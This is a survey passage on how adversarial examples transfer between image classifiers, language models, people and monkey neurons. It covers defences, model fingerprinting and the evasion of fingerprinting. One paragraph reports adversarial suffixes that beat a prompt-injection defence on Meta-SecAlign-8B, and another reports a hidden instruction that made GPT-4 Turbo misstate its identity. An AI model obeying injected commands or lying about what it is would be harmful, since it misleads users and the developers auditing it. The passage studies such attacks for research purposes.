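The direct attack is stronger than the transferred one on the ordinary networks, as expected, but weaker on the adversarially trained ones. For example, the direct attack adds less than 2 percentage points to the second Inception ResNet's normal error rate, while a transferred attack, made without access to its weights, adds about 11.

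This can happen because the network's own gradient produces its training examples. Training can lower the loss on these examples by making the network robust, or by bending the loss surface near each picture so that the gradient points in a poor direction for an attack. The measurements fit the second possibility better. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had longer gradients than the ordinary one, so its gradients had not vanished. But the cosine between its one-step and multi-step perturbations was only 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary network, and its one-step examples were less effective on other networks. A random first step takes the attacker out of the distorted area, which is why it raises the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%.

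Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy, in which some of the training examples come from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network can't distort. They tested the result with 20 transferred attacks and recorded the highest error rate. For Inception ResNet v2, this was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with one-step adversarial training and 27.0% with ensemble adversarial training. The ensemble-trained network won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers couldn't query the defences.

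The new network still failed against multi-step white-box attacks. The researchers thought this would help attackers without access to the network only if such attacks transferred, which they seldom did at the time. By 2020, a better transfer attack had cut the network's accuracy to 22%. Similarly, the competition's eventual winner averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the attacks, but only 11.8% against some of them. Both defences had seemed strong partly because the transferred attacks were weak.

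### When a transferred attack beats a white-box one

If transferred examples fool a target more often than the white-box attack on that same target, as in the table, the evaluation's white-box attack is broken. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that black-box attacks are a subset of white-box attacks. An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and send the transferred example, so the best white-box attack can't do worse than a transferred one.

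The comparison must use the same target, images, goal and budget. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, one-step examples computed on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 slightly more often than they fooled ResNet-50. That isn't evidence of masking, because VGG-16 may simply be easier to fool. The relevant comparison would be with a one-step attack computed on VGG-16.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a transfer test for every new defence. It suggests three sources for the attacks: an undefended version of the same network, a strong adversarially trained network, and a group of networks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists other warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or attacks fail on some images even with no limit on the size of the change. The last sign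 is especially clear, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image.

Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on one-step adversarial examples of two perturbation sizes, then attacked them with the one-step method, computed either on the classifiers themselves or on a substitute model. The experiments show how to interpret the comparison between the two attacks and where it stops being useful.

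| Budget in training | Budget in attack | Success, computed on the target | Success, computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the direct attack is clearly broken. The difference in the third row is too small to mean much, and in the fourth the direct attack does better. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training with the larger budget had blocked their black-box attack. But a one-step attack is weak, and a better attack could achieve far more than either column shows.

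The test can therefore prove that a white-box attack was poor, when a transferred attack beats it, but it can't prove that the white-box attack was good. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a popular list of five warning signs of masking. Researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence didn't rely on masking, but defences that add random noise inside the network can pass all five checks and still fail against an attack designed for them.

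## Defences and model identification that rely on weak transfer

If a network's weights stay secret, an attacker has to rely on transfer or on queries. Some defences therefore protect a network only against attacks computed on other networks, which reduces its accuracy much less than protecting it against white-box attacks. Model owners also use perturbations that don't transfer, because an input that works on only one model can reveal who is running that model.

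### Training against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence against attackers who download a public network, compute adversarial examples on it and send them to the target service. The defence assumes that these attackers can't train their own network and that the service can block long runs of queries.

With adversarial training, the defender has to recompute the attacks as the network's weights change. PubDef uses attacks on fixed public networks instead. At each step it picks one of them at random and minimises

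L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x′, y)

where x′ is a version of x that fools the public network. Because x′ doesn't depend on θ, the defender can compute all the perturbed images in advance. Over 50 passes through the data, this takes about half as long as adversarial training.

For CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues trained against four public networks: one with ordinary training, two adversarially trained with different norms, and one trained to cope with corrupted images. The variety of networks mattered more than the number. Leaving out the last network lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 percentage points, while training against all 24 public networks in the study raised it by only about 1 point.

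They then ran 11 attack methods on each of the 24 networks. The table shows accuracy under whichever of the 264 combinations lowered it most.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 63.0% | 36.2% |
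| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef had seen only three or four of the 264 combinations in training, so transferred attacks must have a lot in common.

An attacker with the weights reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack, which queries the model instead of using its weights, reduced accuracy to 8.8% after 1,000 queries per image. Adding random noise to every input raised that to 79.8% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images to 88.9%, removing most of PubDef's advantage over adversarial training.

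The results for transferred attacks may also be too favourable. In the tests, the attacker uses the same combination for every image, but an attacker who can send several versions of an image should do better. The tests also predate attacks such as OPS, and ensemble adversarial training, a similar defence, did much worse once better transfer attacks appeared. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might get past PubDef by training a private source network.

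Hiding the defence as well as the weights may help. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks on defended networks worked better, on average, when the source network was defended too.

### Combining networks that fail differently

Another defence averages the outputs of several networks, so that an attack has to fool most of them. This helps little if the networks share weaknesses, as ordinary networks often do. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains the networks in an ensemble to have different weaknesses.

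Suppose the ensemble contains networks 1 and 2. The method perturbs a picture of a dog until one of network 2's layers responds almost as it would to a picture of a ship, though a person still sees a dog. Network 1 then trains on this picture with the label "dog", which discourages it from using the patterns that misled network 2. The networks take turns, so each trains on the weaknesses of all the others. None of them has to become robust, because each can rely on non-robust features that the others don't use.

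In an ensemble of three small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with DVERGE, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another, at a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). With an earlier method, the rate was 60% to 70%. But in one DVERGE ensemble of five networks, trained with larger perturbations, 79% of one member's examples fooled another member.

The table gives the accuracy of ensembles of eight networks at the same budget. For transferred attacks, Yang and colleagues made 30 perturbed versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly.

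| Training | No attack | Transferred from ordinary ensembles | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 40.8% |

DVERGE loses little accuracy on ordinary inputs and resists most transferred attacks, but it fails against most white-box ones. Keeping its weights secret doesn't fully protect it either, because accuracy fell from 65.0% to 32.0% when the attacker trained separate DVERGE ensembles and computed attacks on those. Much of the protection therefore depends on the attacker not knowing or not copying the training method.

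Even a perfectly diverse ensemble is vulnerable to white-box attack, and linear scorers show why. Take k scorers whose weight vectors have length 2 and are all perpendicular to each other, and suppose each gives the input a score of 1. The gradient of their average score has length 2/√k, so moving the input against it brings the average to zero at a distance of ε = √k/2. That distance is 0.5 for a single scorer and 1.41 for eight. A white-box attacker therefore needs a perturbation less than three times as large for eight scorers as for one, whereas an attack computed on an outside scorer whose gradient is perpendicular to the ensemble's would never succeed.

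A defender could also pick one member of an ensemble at random for each input. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested this with three DVERGE networks, each about 87% accurate on perturbations computed on the others. A standard white-box attack at 8/255 left the randomised ensemble with 43.36% accuracy, about as good as an adversarially trained network. An attack designed for randomised ensembles left it with 14.88%, so the standard attack had been too weak to measure the ensemble's robustness.

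### A convolutional network and a transformer

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, got diversity without special training by pairing a large ViT with a large convolutional network from the Big Transfer family, which is pretrained on a very big image collection and then trained on the task itself. For each input, the defence picks one of the two networks at random.

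The table shows how often untargeted attacks transferred between the two members and how well a white-box attack on both worked against the pair. The budget was about 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 16/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | ViT to convolutional | Convolutional to ViT | White-box attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.7% | 13.7% | 74.0% |
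| CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 26.3% | 84.4% |
| ImageNet | 26.3% | 13.5% | 91.8% |

The pair is less safe from an attacker with both sets of weights than the transfer rates alone would suggest. On ImageNet, an attack computed on the ViT fools the ViT every time and the convolutional network 26.3% of the time, so it should succeed about 63% of the time against a random choice between them. Mahmood and colleagues attacked both networks at once by adding their gradients together, weighting the ViT's towards the parts of the image it attended to most, and succeeded 91.8% of the time.

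Attackers without the weights did much worse. Against an attack that uses only the target's output labels and up to 10,000 queries per image, the pair was more accurate than a single network by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Mahmood and colleagues also trained a substitute on all of CIFAR-10's training images, labelled by the target. Against examples computed on this substitute, the pair's accuracy was 57%, 26.2 points higher than a single network's. The defence barely reduced accuracy on unattacked images, where the pair averaged 98.2% on CIFAR-10.

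Some of the resistance to queries may come from the random choice rather than from weak transfer, because the target can return two different labels for the same image during a label-only attack. The substitute was also a single transformer. Mahmood and colleagues' main tests did not include the joint attack on a public transformer and a public convolutional network, which an attacker who guessed the design could run.

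Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers has since become much easier at 16/255, the budget used here for ImageNet. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that, at this budget, plain projected gradient descent computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a ViT on only 3.0% of images. The same attack computed on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled ordinary convolutional networks 68% to 79% of the time. OPS computed on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, fooled the ViT on 92.8% of images. Transfer was still weak at 4/255, where OPS computed on ResNet-50 fooled the ViT on 8.2% of images. A pair like Mahmood and colleagues' is therefore a reasonable defence against small transferred perturbations but a doubtful one against large ones.

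### Secret models with public relatives

Weights can be hard to keep secret. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can recover them from software that runs on users' devices, and cite a study that did this with Google's phishing filter. An attacker may not even need the exact weights if a closely related model is public.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested whether attacks transfer between purifiers, which clean a picture before a classifier sees it, for example by blurring it, compressing it or rebuilding it with a diffusion model. An attack computed through one public purifier succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images when the defender used a different purifier, at a budget of only 4/255. Hiding only the purifier therefore gives almost no protection. The attack used the gradients of the defender's classifier, the same ResNet-50 in every test, so the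 experiment doesn't measure how much hiding the classifier too would help. The paper also warns that switching between purifiers at random may fail because attacks transfer between them.

The evidence is weaker for adversarially trained classifiers with different designs. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, plain attacks transferred between them 5.8% of the time on average. White-box attacks on the same classifiers succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time, so the low transfer rate is partly due to the targets' own robustness.

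Language models show the same risk. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a public model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text the model processes. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) computed a suffix on a related Llama model with an earlier version of the same defence, and it succeeded on Meta-SecAlign-8B 63.9% of the time. Suffixes computed on defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked. Five more optimisation steps using Meta-SecAlign-8B's own weights raised the rate to 78.3%, so most of that success was possible without access to the weights.

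### Suffixes that identify a language model

A company that suspects an app of using its language model without permission usually can't inspect the app's weights, and asking the model its name is unreliable. When Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues asked models their names in *TRAP* (2024), Mixtral answered "BlenderBot 3.0", and a short hidden instruction made GPT-4 Turbo answer that it was Claude.

TRAP uses an adversarial suffix instead. The owner starts with a request such as "Write a random string composed of 4 digits", chooses a secret number, and runs GCG on the model's weights until it finds a suffix that makes the model give that number. Other models should still answer roughly at random. The owner then sends the request and suffix to the suspected app and checks whether the reply is the secret number.

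Gubri and colleagues wanted suffixes that do not transfer, unlike jailbreakers, so they optimised on one model instead of several and ran the search for 1,500 steps instead of the usual 500, which overfits the suffix to that model. They also banned digits and 445 words related to numbers, because an unrestricted search tends to put the answer in the suffix. One suffix contained "forty seven" and "XIII", and a different model answered 4713. In a comparison of filters for Llama 2, the full ban cut false alarms from 3.82% to 0.13%.

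The table gives the detection rate for each model, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Model | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 99.3% (0.83%) | 95.2% (0.20%) | 76.8% (0.001%) |
| Guanaco-7B | 100% (0.81%) | 100% (0.01%) | 96.0% (0.001%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 96.0% (0.10%) | 97.0% (0.01%) | 75.5% (0.001%) |

The 0.001% figures are just the chance of guessing a five-digit number. Gubri and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 100 suffixes from nine other models, and 9,000 answers are too few to measure a rate that low. The four-digit rates are good enough for a first check. If an owner tests 1,000 apps and five of them use Llama 2, one suffix per app should find nearly all five and produce about two false alarms. A second suffix would remove most of the false alarms, provided the two suffixes don't produce them on the same models.

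Even closely related models gave different answers. A suffix that worked on the 7-billion-weight version of a model never produced the secret number on the 13-billion-weight version. A later method, *SRAF* (2025), had a higher false-alarm rate, though it was mostly below 5% across eight other model families.

TRAP works only if the suffix and the number stay secret until the test and the app passes the suffix to the model unchanged. The weights don't need to be secret, since the suspect already has them. Some system prompts (the standing instructions an app gives its model) also made the suffixes unreliable.

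### Apps that filter suspicious requests

Gubri and colleagues expected that a dishonest app could block their suffixes by rejecting text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Nasery, Contente and colleagues confirmed this for similar methods in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025). They measured perplexity with a small language model and found almost no overlap between the scores of real users' requests and those of 128 identifying requests made with GCG. An app that rejected high-perplexity requests always evaded all three GCG-based methods they tested, with little effect on ordinary users.

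TRAP was not one of the ten methods in that study, but its suffixes come from the same kind of search and look just as strange. *RAFP* (2025) acknowledges that a perplexity filter could defeat its identifying requests too. Gubri and colleagues suggest penalising high perplexity during the search, as some jailbreakers do, but they did not test this.

Nasery and colleagues also defeated methods that train a secret question and answer into the model. Against these methods, the app can suppress answers in which the model is unusually confident. For seven of the ten methods, this or another attack succeeded without relying on the perplexity filter alone. It worked on 94% to 100% of the secret questions, except for the most resistant method, where it worked on 65%.

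*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports better resistance. The owner still detected nearly every model when the app's operator knew only the general method, but could no longer detect a model once the operator knew the exact identifying requests and fine-tuned it against them. These operators tried to change the model's answers, and the experiment doesn't cover an operator who refuses strange requests.

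### Adversarial examples that work only on copies

TRAP is meant to recognise the same model running elsewhere, not a copy that a thief has trained on its answers. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for images that would expose such copies. They call an adversarial example "conferrable" if copies give it the same wrong label as the original network but independently trained networks don't. The score is

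share of copies fooled × (1 − share of independent networks fooled)

An example that fools 90% of copies and 20% of independent networks scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. To find high-scoring examples, the owner trains 18 copies and 18 independent networks, optimises the perturbation on all of them, and keeps only examples that score at least 0.95.

The scores were lower on networks not used in the search. At a perturbation budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, copies gave the expected wrong label 85% of the time and independent networks 42%. At 0.15 the rates were 98% and 75%, so the larger perturbations separated the two groups less well.

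The owner therefore needs many examples and a threshold. At a budget of 0.025, Lukas and colleagues called a network a copy if it gave the expected label on at least 75% of the examples. In a test on ten unseen networks, the method ranked every copy above every independent network, for a perfect score of 1.0 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and an older method scored 0.63. A perfect score on so few networks can't establish a low false-alarm rate, but the gap of about 30 percentage points between well-trained copies and independent networks is more reassuring.

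These images are harder to filter than TRAP's suffixes. A detector trained to spot adversarial examples scored only 0.67 on the same measure at budgets up to 0.025. The method also survived fine-tuning and the removal of many of the network's weights, so it can still work after the original weights leak. But a thief who used adversarial training to make the copy reduced agreement to 15%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The owner must also keep the test images secret, since a thief who knew them could change the copy's answers to them.

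Keeping a network's weights secret may not protect it. An attacker can train a copy by querying the network, and the copy picks up some of its weaknesses that independently trained networks lack. The attacker can then search the copy for those weaknesses. PubDef and similar defences consider only the weaknesses that an attacker can find on public networks.

Identification can also mistake an independently trained network for a copy. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes a dishonest accuser who trains a network on similar data, deliberately makes adversarial examples that transfer well, and presents the mistakes a competitor's network makes on them as proof of theft. The accusation works because the examples also fool networks that were not copied from the accuser's. Whoever judges the dispute could test the same images on several networks known to be independent,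 but would first have to find or train them.

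## Whether perturbations made on networks fool people

Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so anyone who wants to fool a person with an adversarial perturbation has to compute it on a network and see whether it transfers. People therefore encounter only transferred examples.

This makes it unfair to conclude, as people often do, that human vision is far more robust than a network because a person still sees an elephant in a slightly altered image that the network calls a clock. The attacker had the network's weights and nothing comparable for the person. Like linear scorer B in the earlier example, the person might be just as fragile as the network and still resist a perturbation computed on it.

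Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, give two possible explanations for people's apparent resistance. Brains may be more robust than networks, perhaps because of feedback connections that most image classifiers lack. Or brains may be highly vulnerable to perturbations that nobody can find, because the ones computed on networks don't transfer to brains, which are so different.

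### What a fair comparison needs

A fairer test compares the person with a network that the attacker also had no access to. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) do this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* with a "surrogate", a network with the same design and training as the source network but a different random seed. This comparison still favours the person, because the surrogate has far more in common with the source than a brain does.

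The person and the network also have to receive the same picture. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that some perturbations are too small for an ordinary 8-bit display to show, and that the eye blurs others. If the screen or the eye removes a perturbation, a person's correct answer is not evidence about how the brain would handle it.

People and networks should also answer the same question, because a classifier must pick from a fixed list of labels while a person can describe a strange pattern in any words. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people a list of labels and found that they could often guess which one a network had chosen, though guessing the label is not the same as being fooled. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found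 that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and labels. They think people had mostly guessed from superficial features such as colour.

### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations on ten ImageNet networks at once, with an added layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. They showed 38 people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations were as large as 32/255, twice the common limit, and were visible, but people with unlimited time generally still gave the right label.

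As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation kept its size and texture but changed the answers of two held-out networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. This was true of 22 of 35 people with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in errors, apparently from the same data. By contrast, the attacks succeeded on the held-out networks 57% to 89% of the time.

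A perturbation could cause errors just by degrading the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed people pictures that fitted neither label, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and made them choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of labels, people picked the attacker's label more than half the time, which degrading the picture wouldn't explain.

Some of the extra errors may still come from the perturbations covering parts of the picture that people needed, a possibility Veerabadran and colleagues accept. When they repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people were wrong on 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of controls.

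### Small shifts in choice with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and about 390 people in each. People saw two versions of one picture side by side for as long as they liked. In the most convincing experiment, one version of a picture (of an omelette, for example) was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their answers changed with the question, so they weren't simply picking the sharper or less distorted picture.

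In all three experiments, people chose the answer the attack was meant to produce more often than the 50% expected from guessing, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. With a perturbation of only 2/255, they chose it on 52% of trials. The figure was 85.3% for a network that was not used to compute the perturbations.

Neither the person nor that network was attacked directly, so unequal access to weights can't explain why the human figure moved 2 points from chance and the network's moved 35. Inattentive answers pull the human figure towards 50%, but the researchers consider this a minor factor. The network was still at a disadvantage because it resembled the source networks much more closely than a person does. Li, Wang and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly even between networks of the same design if they learned in different ways, and people don't learn to see by sorting labelled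 photographs. The gap could therefore arise because human vision is more robust or because the brain is less similar to the source networks.

The network used to compute a perturbation also affected people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two pictures, one with a perturbation computed on a convolutional network and one with a perturbation computed on a transformer, both aimed at the same label. Participants chose the transformer's picture as looking more like the label about 60% to 63% of the time. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

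### Perturbations from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo got much stronger effects by changing the network on which they computed the perturbations. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 and three that they had adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In total, 119 people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and sorted them into nine animal categories. The main results are for perturbations with an L2 size of 30, which is a root-mean-square change of about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. Random noise of that size doesn't stop people recognising a picture.

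Perturbations computed on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from the robust network, trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real picture of the target category, within the same budget, worked no better than leaving the original picture unchanged. As with attacks on other networks, perturbations from the robust network probably worked better because it relies less on features that only one network uses.

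A failed transfer attack therefore does not establish robustness. People seemed immune at this budget when the perturbations came from the ordinary network, but changing only the source was enough to disrupt them. Comparing people with a robust surrogate is fairer and shows a much smaller human advantage, since people needed a perturbation about twice as large for the same amount of disruption.

It is less clear that these people were fooled. Changes of this size are easy to see. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that at an L2 size above 20, someone can change what people report simply by pasting another object into the picture. If nine answers in ten change, the picture may really look like something else. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds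 made little difference, which suggests the effect doesn't depend on a hurried glance, but nobody in this experiment had unlimited time.

### Attacks on neurons in monkey visual cortex

Guo and colleagues trained a network to imitate the brain they were attacking, rather than relying on whatever the two already shared. They targeted 21 recording sites in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects.

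The researchers started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and added a new output layer to predict the response of each site. They computed perturbations to raise or lower each predicted response as much as possible, showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures, and retrained the whole model on the recordings. They repeated this over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of perturbations with an L2 size of 1 grew by a factor of 2.7.

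To compare neurons with artificial units, the researchers took the largest change in response they could cause and divided it by the normal variation in response across ordinary pictures. By this measure, units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites.

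A small perturbation could make an individual site respond about as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. The perturbation had an L2 size of 2.5, a root-mean-square change of less than 2 steps out of 255 in pixel value. At an L2 size of 10, the average response to the perturbed pictures was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from the favourite category.

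The method was still a black-box attack, because the gradients always came from the model. It resembles Papernot and colleagues' substitute training, with the responses of the monkey's neurons in place of a target network's outputs. Daily feedback from the real target made it much stronger than an ordinary transfer attack. A white-box attack would have found effects at least as large, so the monkey's measured sensitivity is a lower bound. For the artificial units, the researchers attacked the unit itself from 100 random starting points and kept the best result.

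The monkey's sites had the easier test and were still slightly more sensitive than the robust networks, so better access to the brain would widen that difference. It might also shrink the sites' tenfold advantage over the ordinary network.

The experiment concerns single sites, and the monkey only had to look at the pictures, not identify what was in them. In a separate test, people asked to distinguish original pictures from ones perturbed at an L2 size of 1 were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why vision can seem so stable when its neurons are this sensitive. Recognition may be less robust than people think, or the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons or in a later area.

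### Better models of the brain

More recent work suggests that the quality of the model limits these attacks. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded about ten IT sites at a time in three monkeys, fitted a model overnight and showed perturbed pictures the next day. They could raise the activity of chosen sites with nearly invisible changes to the pictures. In tests that aimed at particular combinations of sites, the intended change averaged 2.7 times the normal variation and was about two and a half times the size of the side effects. The model consistently predicted larger changes than they measured, as expected when an attack is optimised on an imperfect copy.

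Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared models built on an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. Both predicted neurons' responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. But when the researchers used each model to make pictures meant to raise or lower a response in even steps, the robust model gave much better control. The average correlation between intended and measured responses was 0.86 in one monkey and 0.71 in another with the robust model, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 with the ordinary one. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, also stress that good prediction doesn't ensure control. An attack can therefore fail because of the model used to compute it, even if that model predicts responses well, so such a failure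 is weak evidence that the neurons are robust.

*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model to choose where to apply electric current directly to the visual cortex of two macaques. The stimulation shifted their choices in the intended direction, though by less than the model predicted. This is closer to a representation-space attack than to an adversarial picture, so it doesn't show how easily a picture could do the same.

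Attacks on a particular person are at an earlier stage. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on individual people's answers and used them to make pictures meant to push two people towards different choices. The individual fine-tuning raised the models' accuracy on natural images by only about 2%, so they did not closely imitate any one person.

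### Signs that brains are more robust

Some indirect evidence favours real robustness. Biological neurons respond slightly differently each time they receive the same input, and *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that similar noise makes artificial networks harder to attack. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (2026) reports that using brain recordings to guide training also makes networks more robust. Both results suggest that brains have features that can make networks more robust, but neither measures how robust a brain is. A network can gain some robustness from such a feature and still be easy to fool.

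Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compare people and networks more directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, although their pictures are not slightly altered photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two adversarially trained classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

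The experiment attacked four classifiers, two at a time. On pictures aimed at them, the four agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. These figures had to average 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one. But one classifier could have agreed with people noticeably more often than the others, and none did. On pictures aimed at other classifiers, the same four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Being the target therefore made a classifier's answers look much less like people's, and the experiment never made people the target.

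The researchers also tested 17 robust classifiers that they hadn't used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures weren't made to target either group, so direct attack can't explain the 14-point difference. Transfer may explain part of it, because the 17 classifiers are more similar than people are to the four that were attacked.

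People might look less consistent if someone could tailor pictures to one person's brain. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2015 suggestion by Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because targeting an individual is difficult. Their experiment can't test this because all its pictures targeted machines.
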